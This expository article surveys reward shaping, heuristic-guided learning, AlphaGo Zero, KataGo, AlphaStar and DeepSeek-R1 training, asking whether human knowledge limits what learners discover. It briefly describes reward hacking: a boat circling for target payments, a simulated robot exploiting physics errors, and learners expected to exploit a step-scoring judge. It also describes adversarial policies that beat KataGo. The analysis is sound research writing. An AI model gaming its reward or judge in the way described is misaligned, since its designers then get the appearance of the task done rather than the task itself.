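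Many newer bonuses don't depend only on the current and next state. One common kind encourages exploration by rewarding a learner for reaching situations it can't yet predict. In one experiment that Forbes and colleagues cite, such a learner got stuck in front of a screen of flashing random images, which never became predictable. Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to bonuses that depend on the learner's whole history but not on its later actions, and they give a way to convert such a bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policy. In two small test environments, the converted bonuses kept the learner from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for another method without several of the earlier assumptions. It reports that this method performed better in a difficult environment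 than others that preserve the optimal policy.

Proofs that more general bonuses are safe can be wrong. A 2015 method was meant to convert any ordinary reward function into a safe bonus. Forbes and colleagues report that Behboudian and others showed in 2022 that the method guarantees only that the first action of each run is optimal under the original reward, and that later actions may not be.

### What the theorem doesn't promise

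The theorem concerns the best policy, which a learner with limited time may never find. Many learners keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with estimates higher by $\Phi(s)$. So the potential is a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. If training stops before the guess is fully corrected, the policy still depends partly on it.

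A good guess doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Müller and Kudenko tested the best possible potential, the true value of each state under the optimal policy, on the task of crossing a 25 by 25 grid between opposite corners. With this potential, every optimal action earns zero and every other action earns less, so the learner only has to recognise which actions earn zero.

When all the Q-values started at 0, the learner found good routes quickly but took much longer to become consistent. When they all started at 1 or −1, it hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than a good one the learner has tried, so it has to try them all. Starting at −1 means the first action it tries may look better than the rest, even if it is a poor one. Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential to compensate for unsuitable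 starting values. But final states have to keep a potential of zero, so the constant can make ending the episode look far too attractive or too unattractive early in training.

The bonus can also be misleading at individual steps. Suppose the potential is the number of metres a boat has covered and the discount factor is 0.99. A boat that moves from 60 metres to 60.5 gets

$$0.99 \cdot 60.5 - 60 = -0.105,$$

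a penalty for progress. Later bonuses make up for it in the total, but a learner that hasn't yet seen them may start to avoid moving forward in small steps.

### Trading accuracy for speed

Since a potential-based bonus preserves the original problem, the learner still has to work out the distant consequences of each action. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, propose making the problem itself easier. The designer supplies a guess $h(s)$ of the best return obtainable from each state, based on knowledge of the task or on earlier data. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 then determines how far the learner relies on its own experience instead of the guess. The learner trains with the reward and discount factor

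$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$ is the average guess for the next state.

At $\lambda = 1$ the problem is unchanged. At $\lambda = 0$ the learner looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that, and values in between make it look a moderate distance ahead. A discount factor of $\gamma$ makes rewards matter over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the original problem with $\gamma = 0.99$ spans about 100 steps. Setting $\lambda = 0.95$ shortens that to about 17 steps, which makes learning much easier.

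The new problem may have a different best policy, and Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting loss splits into two parts. If $V^*$ is the best possible return from the start and $V^\pi$ is the return of the policy $\pi$ that the learner found, both under the original reward, then

$$V^* - V^\pi = \text{regret} + \text{bias}.$$

The *regret* is the loss from solving the new problem imperfectly, and the *bias* is the loss from solving it instead of the original. There is no bias at $\lambda = 1$. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the new problem easier, which tends to reduce regret, but also gives a bad guess more influence.

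Suppose a learner chooses between two options whose rewards arrive one step later. Option A is truly worth 10, but the designer guesses 2. Option B is worth 6, and the designer guesses 5. Ignoring a discount that affects both equally, the new problem values them at

$$A:\ 10\lambda + 2(1-\lambda) = 2 + 8\lambda, \qquad B:\ 6\lambda + 5(1-\lambda) = 5 + \lambda.$$

| Weight on experience, $\lambda$ | Value of A | Value of B | Best choice in the new problem |
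|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | B |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | B |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 5.4 | 5.4 | Either |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 5.6 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | A |

Until $\lambda$ passes $3/7$, a learner that solves the new problem perfectly picks the wrong option and loses 4 points, all from bias. At $\lambda = 1$, a learner that picks B because it hasn't had enough practice also loses 4 points, but all from regret.

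Guesses don't have to be accurate to be useful. Adding 100 to both guesses would change nothing, because only the differences between states matter. Cheng and colleagues also show that guessing too high can cause bias in any state the learner visits, whereas guessing too low causes it only in states that the best policy visits, so they recommend cautious guesses. In the example both guesses are too low, and the one for A causes the harm because the best policy chooses A. People are likely to guess too low for a solution that nobody has tried, so a cautious heuristic can still steer the learner away from unexpected discoveries.

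In experiments with simulated robots, the method usually sped up learning. One task was to move a robot arm's tip to a target, with a reward of −1 at every step until it arrived. Cheng and colleagues based their guess mainly on the distance to the target. Their learner reached the best performance much faster than a standard learner. The standard learner struggled, as did one given a potential-based bonus. On four other tasks, they computed the guess from earlier attempts by partly trained policies. The method again sped up learning, although the gain on one task was minor, and on a swimming task the learner may have settled on a worse policy.

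Potential-based shaping did even worse in these experiments than the original reward. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happened because shaping changed the size of the rewards, to which popular learning algorithms are very sensitive. The comparison may favour their method somewhat, because they first tuned the standard learner and then tuned the schedule for $\lambda$ separately for each task and each guess. But it shows that a bonus can make a learner perform worse even when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

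### Fading the heuristic out

Designers can try to get both the speed and the right final objective by using the heuristic early in training and then withdrawing it. Cheng and colleagues do this by gradually raising $\lambda$ towards 1. PIES (Behboudian et al., 2022) multiplies the shaping bonus by a number that falls to zero during training. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) argues that hand-tuned bonuses for robots may suit only one phase of training, so it adapts them as the robot learns.

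Once the heuristic is gone, the objective again ranks every policy correctly. In the boat example, if we lower the payment per target from 1 to 0, finishing becomes the best policy once the payment drops below about 0.52. But a boat that has only circled has never received the prize for finishing. When the payments reach zero, it earns nothing from circling and has no reward to guide it elsewhere, which is the problem shaping was meant to solve. It has learned to steer, though, so it may find the finish sooner than an untrained boat would.

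Options A and B have the same problem. A learner switches to A at $\lambda = 3/7$ only if it has tried A often enough to estimate its value at about 10. If it has spent its training on B, its estimate for A may still be close to the designer's guess of 2, and it will keep choosing B even at $\lambda = 1$. Fading out a heuristic corrects a wrong ranking only if the learner keeps exploring the options that the heuristic ranked too low.

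Deciding when to phase out the bonus is also difficult. As Forbes and colleagues point out, PIES preserves the best policy by leaving out the bonus for part of training, so the designer has to balance the bonus's benefits against its drawbacks. The learner loses most of the help if the bonus fades too soon, but has little time to correct what it learned from the bonus if it fades too late.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, a one-legged robot learns to hop. The best schedule kept $\lambda$ close to 0.95 throughout, so the heuristic hardly faded, and performance dropped when they raised $\lambda$ above 0.98. The robot learned better with a slightly wrong objective, as the Atari agents did with clipped rewards.

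## Do learners go further without human examples and built-in knowledge?

Designers can also leave human knowledge out from the start instead of withdrawing it during training. The best-known attempt is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used no human games, yet it became stronger than the AlphaGo programs that had learned from them. Go has exact rules and a computer can play millions of games, so the result may not carry over to tasks without these advantages.

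### Why imitation can set a ceiling

*Demonstrations* are recordings of human behaviour for a learner to imitate. In Go, an imitating network gives every legal move a probability, and its loss is lower the more probability it gave to the move the expert played. Suppose that in a certain kind of position, experts play the best move 60% of the time and the same mistake 40% of the time. If the network gives the best move a probability of $p$ and the mistake $1-p$, its average loss is

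$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. A network that was certain of the best move would have an infinite loss, because it would give no probability to a move that experts often play. The objective therefore rewards the network for making the mistake as often as the experts do.

An imitator can still play better than the people it copies. If it always picks its most probable move, it will play the best move every time in this example, because only a minority of experts get it wrong. But if 60% of experts make the mistake, the imitator will make it every time. Imitation also doesn't train it to play good moves that no expert has tried.

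Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give two reasons to avoid human data, which are that it is expensive and that it may impose this ceiling. But the ceiling applies only to systems that learn purely by imitation. AlphaGo Lee, the version that played Move 37 and defeated Lee Sedol, first learned to predict human moves and then improved through reinforcement learning.

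### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate $v$, between −1 and 1, of whether the current player will win. The weights start out random, and training repeats four steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program uses the rules to explore 1,600 possible continuations. It favours moves that the network thinks are likely and moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Some random noise gives unlikely moves a chance too.
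2. **Play.** The program plays both sides, mostly choosing the moves that the search explored most. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. **Learn.** The network trains to predict which moves the search explored most and who won.
4. **Compare.** The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

If $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$, $p(a)$ is the network's probability for that move, and $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the network's loss is

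$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. The second term is the loss from imitation, with the search in place of the human expert.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 90% and move B 10%. The search finds that B leads to better positions and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 explorations on it. Training then raises the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%. The next search starts from this better guess, so it can find improvements that the previous one missed. The examples the network learns from therefore improve as it does, unlike recorded human games, which stay the same.

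### What the matches show

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's specialised chips while its opponent used 48. A version with a larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

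Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge, but it differed from its opponents in other ways too.

| Opponent | Result for AlphaGo Zero | Differences besides the use of human games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Won 100–0 | Hand-made inputs, network design, search method, hardware |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 89–11 | Hand-made inputs, and fast simulated games to help judge positions |
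| Network of the same design that imitated human games | Stronger within 24 hours of training | No self-play at all |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is the most famous result, but it is the weakest evidence about the effect of learning from human games, because the two programs also had different network designs. Silver and colleagues tested the effect of design separately by training several networks on the same set of games. A newer type of network raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points (a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games), and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so network design alone might explain most of the gap.

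Master is a better comparison because it used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero was 327 points stronger, which means winning about 87% of games and fits the match result. But Master had human games, hand-made inputs and the simulated games, so we can't tell from the match which of these made it weaker. Silver and colleagues also don't give Master's training time, and it might have become stronger with more training. The match is good evidence that a Go program doesn't need human knowledge of strategy, but weaker evidence that such knowledge does harm.

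The imitating network shows most clearly that agreeing with experts is different from playing well. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professional moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days, but played much worse. Silver and colleagues write that the imitating network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but their table gives it the larger error. It learned from amateur games, so better examples might have let it reach a higher level. And because it never trained by playing itself, the comparison doesn't show whether starting with human games would have limited a program that later trained that way.

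AlphaGo Zero's corner play shows how it went beyond human examples. It rediscovered several standard sequences that professionals use in the corners, and for a while it often played one of them. Later it more often played a previously unknown variation, which a program imitating human games would have had no example of to copy.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, sees computer Go as part of a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a system, which always helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from using far more computation for search and learning instead.

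His other cases are chess, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and other hand-picked features, but neural networks that learn their own features now do much better.

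The argument assumes that computation keeps getting much cheaper and that search and learning keep improving as they use more of it. It also assumes that built-in knowledge interferes with this improvement, since otherwise designers could have both. Sutton accepts that using built-in knowledge and using more computation needn't conflict in principle. In practice, he says, working on one takes researchers' time away from the other, and human knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to use more computation.

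Even if all this is right, a designer needs to know when the general method will overtake the one that uses built-in knowledge. Suppose a system with a lot of built-in knowledge starts at 1,000 points and gains 50 each time the available computation doubles, while a general system starts at 400 and gains 150. They draw level after six doublings, which takes 12 years if computation doubles every two years. A team with a three-year project should therefore build in the knowledge.

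Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, makes this objection in his notes on the essay. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Nielsen also questions the chess case. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them from expert knowledge of chess. One feature adjusted the value of a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture another pawn, and it was critical in the second game of the match. Chess in 1997 is therefore better evidence for combining search with knowledge than for leaving knowledge out. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, later learned to play chess without such features.

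The choice of cases matters too. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. People know how to write the steps of these programs, as they do for bubble sort. Sutton's lesson is about tasks that people can do but can't fully explain, where the knowledge they build in is likely to be incomplete or partly wrong.

### Rules are knowledge too

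Marcus (2018) points out in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that AlphaGo Zero started with built-in knowledge. Its designers gave it the rules and a grid that matched the board. They also built in that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, but left this out for chess, where it isn't true. The network was convolutional, so it could recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board. The designers also gave the program tree search, a method people had developed for games.

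Marcus is right that the claim to have used no human knowledge was too strong, and Silver and colleagues list most of these items themselves. But some knowledge restricts a learner much more than other knowledge. The rules and symmetries of Go hold in every position, so building them in can't exclude the best policy, whereas a rule of thumb can because it has exceptions. For example, all earlier Go programs excluded moves that fill in their own "eyes", the empty points that protect a group of stones from capture, because such moves are usually mistakes. AlphaGo Zero could consider any legal move, including these.

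Tree search is harder to judge. Marcus suspected that DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had neither rules nor tree search, would fail at Go. He inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to what its designers had built in. Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program called QZero without tree search (*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*). Like the Atari system, it uses a form of Q-learning. After five months of self-play on seven graphics processors, it reached 5 dan on an online platform, equivalent to an Elo rating of about 2,000 to 2,100.

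Liu and Wang call QZero comparable to AlphaGo, but only AlphaGo's network without search has a similar rating, about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network alone reached 3,055, and top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800. QZero shows that a learner can become good at Go without tree search, but not that it can become better than people. Its lower rating doesn't show that tree search is necessary either, because it used very little computation and was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it.

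QZero also needed other help. All three attempts to start training failed until Liu and Wang added an initial stage in which the network learned directly from the final results of games. They also made the reward depend on the winning margin, so that the program would compete for every point. A win by half a point earns about 5.4, and a win by 99.5 points earns about 9. Suppose QZero can either secure the narrow win or gamble on the large one, with a 10% chance of losing by half a point. The gamble earns more on average, about 7.6, although a player who only wants to win should take the safe option.

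Marcus also noted that AlphaGo Zero might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of a different size. This is not a general limit of self-play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, a program that learned from self-play on boards of many sizes and uses one network for all of them.

### What built-in knowledge saves

One of the first things people learn in Go is the ladder, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. Each move threatens to capture the stones, and each reply only delays this unless they reach a friendly stone further along the path. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. A likely reason is that a person can see the pattern repeating and skip to the end, whereas the program had to connect stones at opposite ends of the board or search through a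 long series of moves.

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learned without human games, but its designer, Wu, gave it inputs specific to Go. These show which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, how many empty points surround each group, and which areas are completely safe. To test the value of this information, Wu removed all the Go-specific inputs, along with two small adjustments that help games end sooner. In runs of about two days, training then took roughly 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

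This saving is useful, but if the price of computation halves every two years, waiting only about 15 months saves as much. KataGo as a whole needed about 50 times less computation than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's method, and most of that reduction came from techniques other than the Go-specific inputs.

One of the more effective techniques was to have the network also predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. Removing these predictions made training take about 1.65 times as long. Predicting ownership helps because it shows where the network misjudged the position, while a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board decided the game.

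Wu's results are consistent with Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps at first, but the runs were too short to show whether the benefit later disappears. These inputs are unlikely to hold KataGo back, because they are exact facts about the position and the network can learn to ignore any that don't help. By contrast, Hessel and colleagues' Atari experiments removed information by shrinking the screens and turning them grey.

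### Where human examples helped

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used human games throughout its training. Players build an economy and an army in real time and can see only part of what their opponent is doing. AlphaStar takes thousands of actions in a game, choosing each from about $10^{26}$ possibilities.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why a learner might not discover good strategies alone. Suppose it has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but every attempt to switch would make it play worse until it had built them and learned to use them well over thousands of steps.

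AlphaStar therefore began by imitating human players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it received a penalty when its choices differed from those of the policy it had learned by imitation. In part of the training, it also received a reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order of constructing buildings. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data mattered.

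| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, and the easiest opponent supplied with the game scores 418. The version without human data was worse than that opponent.

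AlphaStar did better with the heuristic from human games kept throughout training than with it withdrawn after the first stage. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, whereas keeping the penalty added another 380. Vinyals and colleagues think human data helped the program keep exploring a wide range of strategies.

Imitation alone still produced a weaker player. In online matches with the full system, the imitating version ranked above 84% of human players and the final version above 99.8%. The penalty might also have discouraged strategies that people never use, but it's impossible to tell from this experiment. The version without human data never became good enough to compare, and the tests were short runs on a single map with one type of army. With more computation, that version might have caught up.

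### A weakness that self-play left

KataGo plays Go far better than any person, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beat it almost every time. They trained the program against a fixed copy of KataGo, solely to defeat it. The program is a poor player in general and loses to human amateurs.

An early version of the attacker tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version.

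The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. When KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of games. Even when KataGo used about 10 million search steps per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

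People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

In self-play, a program trains only on the positions that it and its opponents create. If none of these players attacks rings of stones in this way, the program gets almost no practice at judging such rings. KataGo's objective was correct, since it rewarded winning, but its training environment, which includes the opponents, gave it too little practice against this attack.

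KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer version that used only a small amount of search. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network using much more search. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another attacker of this kind, which won 56% of games against a version of KataGo from May 2024. That version had also trained on positions from earlier attacks and used a large amount of search.

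It isn't clear that human games would have prevented this. Wang and colleagues didn't train a version of KataGo with them, and as far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. AlphaStar's designers addressed weaknesses more directly, by training some programs to find them in the main ones. This may make a system harder to exploit, but the online matches didn't test whether an opponent could find a weakness by playing against AlphaStar repeatedly.

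### When attempts are expensive

Go is unusually well suited to self-play. The rules determine the winner, a computer can play millions of games, and search can test an unusual move before the program plays it. Under these conditions and with plenty of computation, designers can leave out human examples and still get a program that plays better than people. Including exact facts about the game saves them time and has little or no downside. Marcus would limit the conclusion to two-player games like Go, where both players see everything, chance plays no part, and one side's gain is the other's loss. StarCraft also has exact rules and a clear winner, but human examples made a large difference there, at least in short training runs.

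Physical tasks are harder still. At one minute per attempt, a robot would need more than nine years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run, and 55 years to match the second. A simulator is faster, but its physics are only approximate, and a learner may exploit the errors, like the robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. For such tasks, human demonstrations may be worth using even though they can limit what a learner finds, particularly if it can later improve on them through its own attempts.

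Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, thinks the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. He credits progress in areas such as protein folding to combining machine learning with knowledge of the subject, including its symmetries. For a robot arm, engineers would build in the lengths of its segments and the angles of its joints, which they can measure, but would be more cautious about specifying how it should hold a brick.

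## Does starting from human text limit what a language model discovers?

Developers train a language model in several stages, including pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict text, most of it written by people, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the same kind of loss as the network that imitated Go experts. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which developers then train by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to questions, and a verifier determines which ones earn a reward. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train models that reason in writing before they answer.

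A language model learns from human examples before it learns from its own attempts, as AlphaStar did. Whether this start limits what it discovers depends on how much the later learning can still change its behaviour.

### Pretraining as a heuristic

Suppose a network chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, and a correct solution is 100 tokens long. A network with random weights would write that solution about once in $10^{500}$ attempts. Other correct solutions exist, but far too few to make success likely. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both play. A network that writes text, starting the same way, would practically never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by concentrating the attempts on things a person might write.

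This doesn't make any solution strictly unreachable, since a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. But it can leave a solution untried. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models, the model writes a group of answers to each question. If answer $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, training makes that answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*,

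$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training, so an approach that its base model would take once in a billion attempts would probably never have come up. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, this shortage of rewards is particularly severe in subjects and styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

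The influence of pretraining can weaken as training goes on. Once a model learns an approach that earns rewards, similar approaches become more likely, and a series of small changes could lead to a solution that the base model would almost never have written. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

### Training without worked solutions

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model explores. For R1-Zero, they took a base model with 671 billion weights and skipped the usual training on worked solutions. They gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to keeping to this format, and did not depend on how the model reasoned. A program checked answers to mathematics problems against the known ones and ran tests on computer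 code.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the human competitors' average. On the hardest level of another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Some of these problems may have been in the pretraining data, but that alone can't explain the improvement, since the base model was trained on the same data.

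R1-Zero's answers also became much longer. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but became frequent after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy the model developed by itself, since nobody had taught it to reflect. But they also doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, which made both the score and the length jump. Some of the added reflection may have appeared only because the model had more room for it.

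The lack of worked solutions applies only to the second stage. The base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this training enabled it to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. To check that the method didn't depend on copying other reasoning models, they also used it on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before the first reasoning model. It then scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version trained in the ordinary way to follow instructions.

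Earlier attempts with two other small models, one about the same size as Qwen2-Math-7B, had produced no meaningful improvement. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model has to be large enough. The success of Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the model's training data matters too.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. Most of its pretraining text was in these two languages, and the reward did not favour keeping to one. The reward was what the designers intended, but it left the model more freedom than they wanted.

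### What the readable version gained and lost

For R1, the version meant for users, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues trained the base model to imitate a few thousand of these examples, then used reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 examples for another round of imitation, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

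| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after imitating the first examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high school mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Programming problems | 50.0% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The model in the middle column is the base model trained on a few thousand examples without reinforcement learning, not a later version of R1-Zero. One would therefore expect it to be worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, so the difference between the first two columns is not good evidence that imitating a human style damaged the model's mathematics.

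The final R1 is a fairer comparison, and it still did worse than R1-Zero on the olympiad and the science questions. This fits the idea that human habits of reasoning restrict the model, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have more potential than people currently expect. However, R1 also trained on a wider range of tasks and with a shorter maximum answer length, and the table can't show which of these differences mattered.

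During R1's training, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language. To test this restriction separately, they trained a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, with and without the reward. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward, whereas with it the model kept to one language and did about as well at mathematics but slightly worse at programming.

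The result comes from a single small model, in which rewarding readable language lowered performance slightly. That loss is worth accepting if people need to follow the reasoning, because readability is then part of the objective. If only the answers matter, the language reward was a slightly harmful heuristic about how to reason.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A verifier that checks only the answer accepts this, although the same method fails on almost any other fraction. Rewarding each step separately, which researchers call *process supervision*, would catch the mistake. It would also help a learner that gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong, by showing where the solution failed.

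Step rewards are a kind of reward shaping, though, and have the same risks. If each correct step earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution in three steps earns 1.3, but a solution with 14 trivial correct steps and a wrong answer earns 1.4. The judge of the steps may also mark down the first step of a good but unfamiliar method. Rewarding only the answer avoids this problem because the method isn't judged.

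Early evidence favoured giving feedback on individual reasoning steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model. They trained a second model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar numbers of wrong answers to school mathematics problems. To get the reasoning right as well, they needed feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it.

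Guo and colleagues tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing R1, but gave up on it. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic labels could be poor and people couldn't label enough steps. If another model judged the steps, they expected the learner to find ways to exploit it, and the judge would then need retraining. They add that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

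These findings are compatible because a judge can be good enough for choosing among finished attempts without being good enough for training. Lightman and colleagues used their judge to choose, and did not train the model that wrote the attempts on the judge's scores. In reinforcement learning, a model makes millions of attempts and learns from every bad step that the judge scores as good.

Rewarding answers is now more common than rewarding steps, but which is better remains an open question in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook published in August, covers both and includes a section on step-level supervision. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures two properties that an answer reward ignores. The first is whether the model's written reasoning affects its answer, which the researchers test by cutting the reasoning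 short at different points and checking whether the answer changes. The second is whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. They conclude that rewarding answers doesn't ensure either property, and they also try rewarding the properties directly. These rewards apply to the reasoning as a whole, so nobody has to define a step.

### New solutions, or the same ones more often?

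A higher average score can mean that a model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more reliably solves those it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

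On a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the average score, but the model can now solve only one of the problems.

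Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, several of which other groups had released. For programming and pictures, most of the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. When the researchers ran the training themselves, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

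A model with many attempts might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. One set of school mathematics problems included 25 that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

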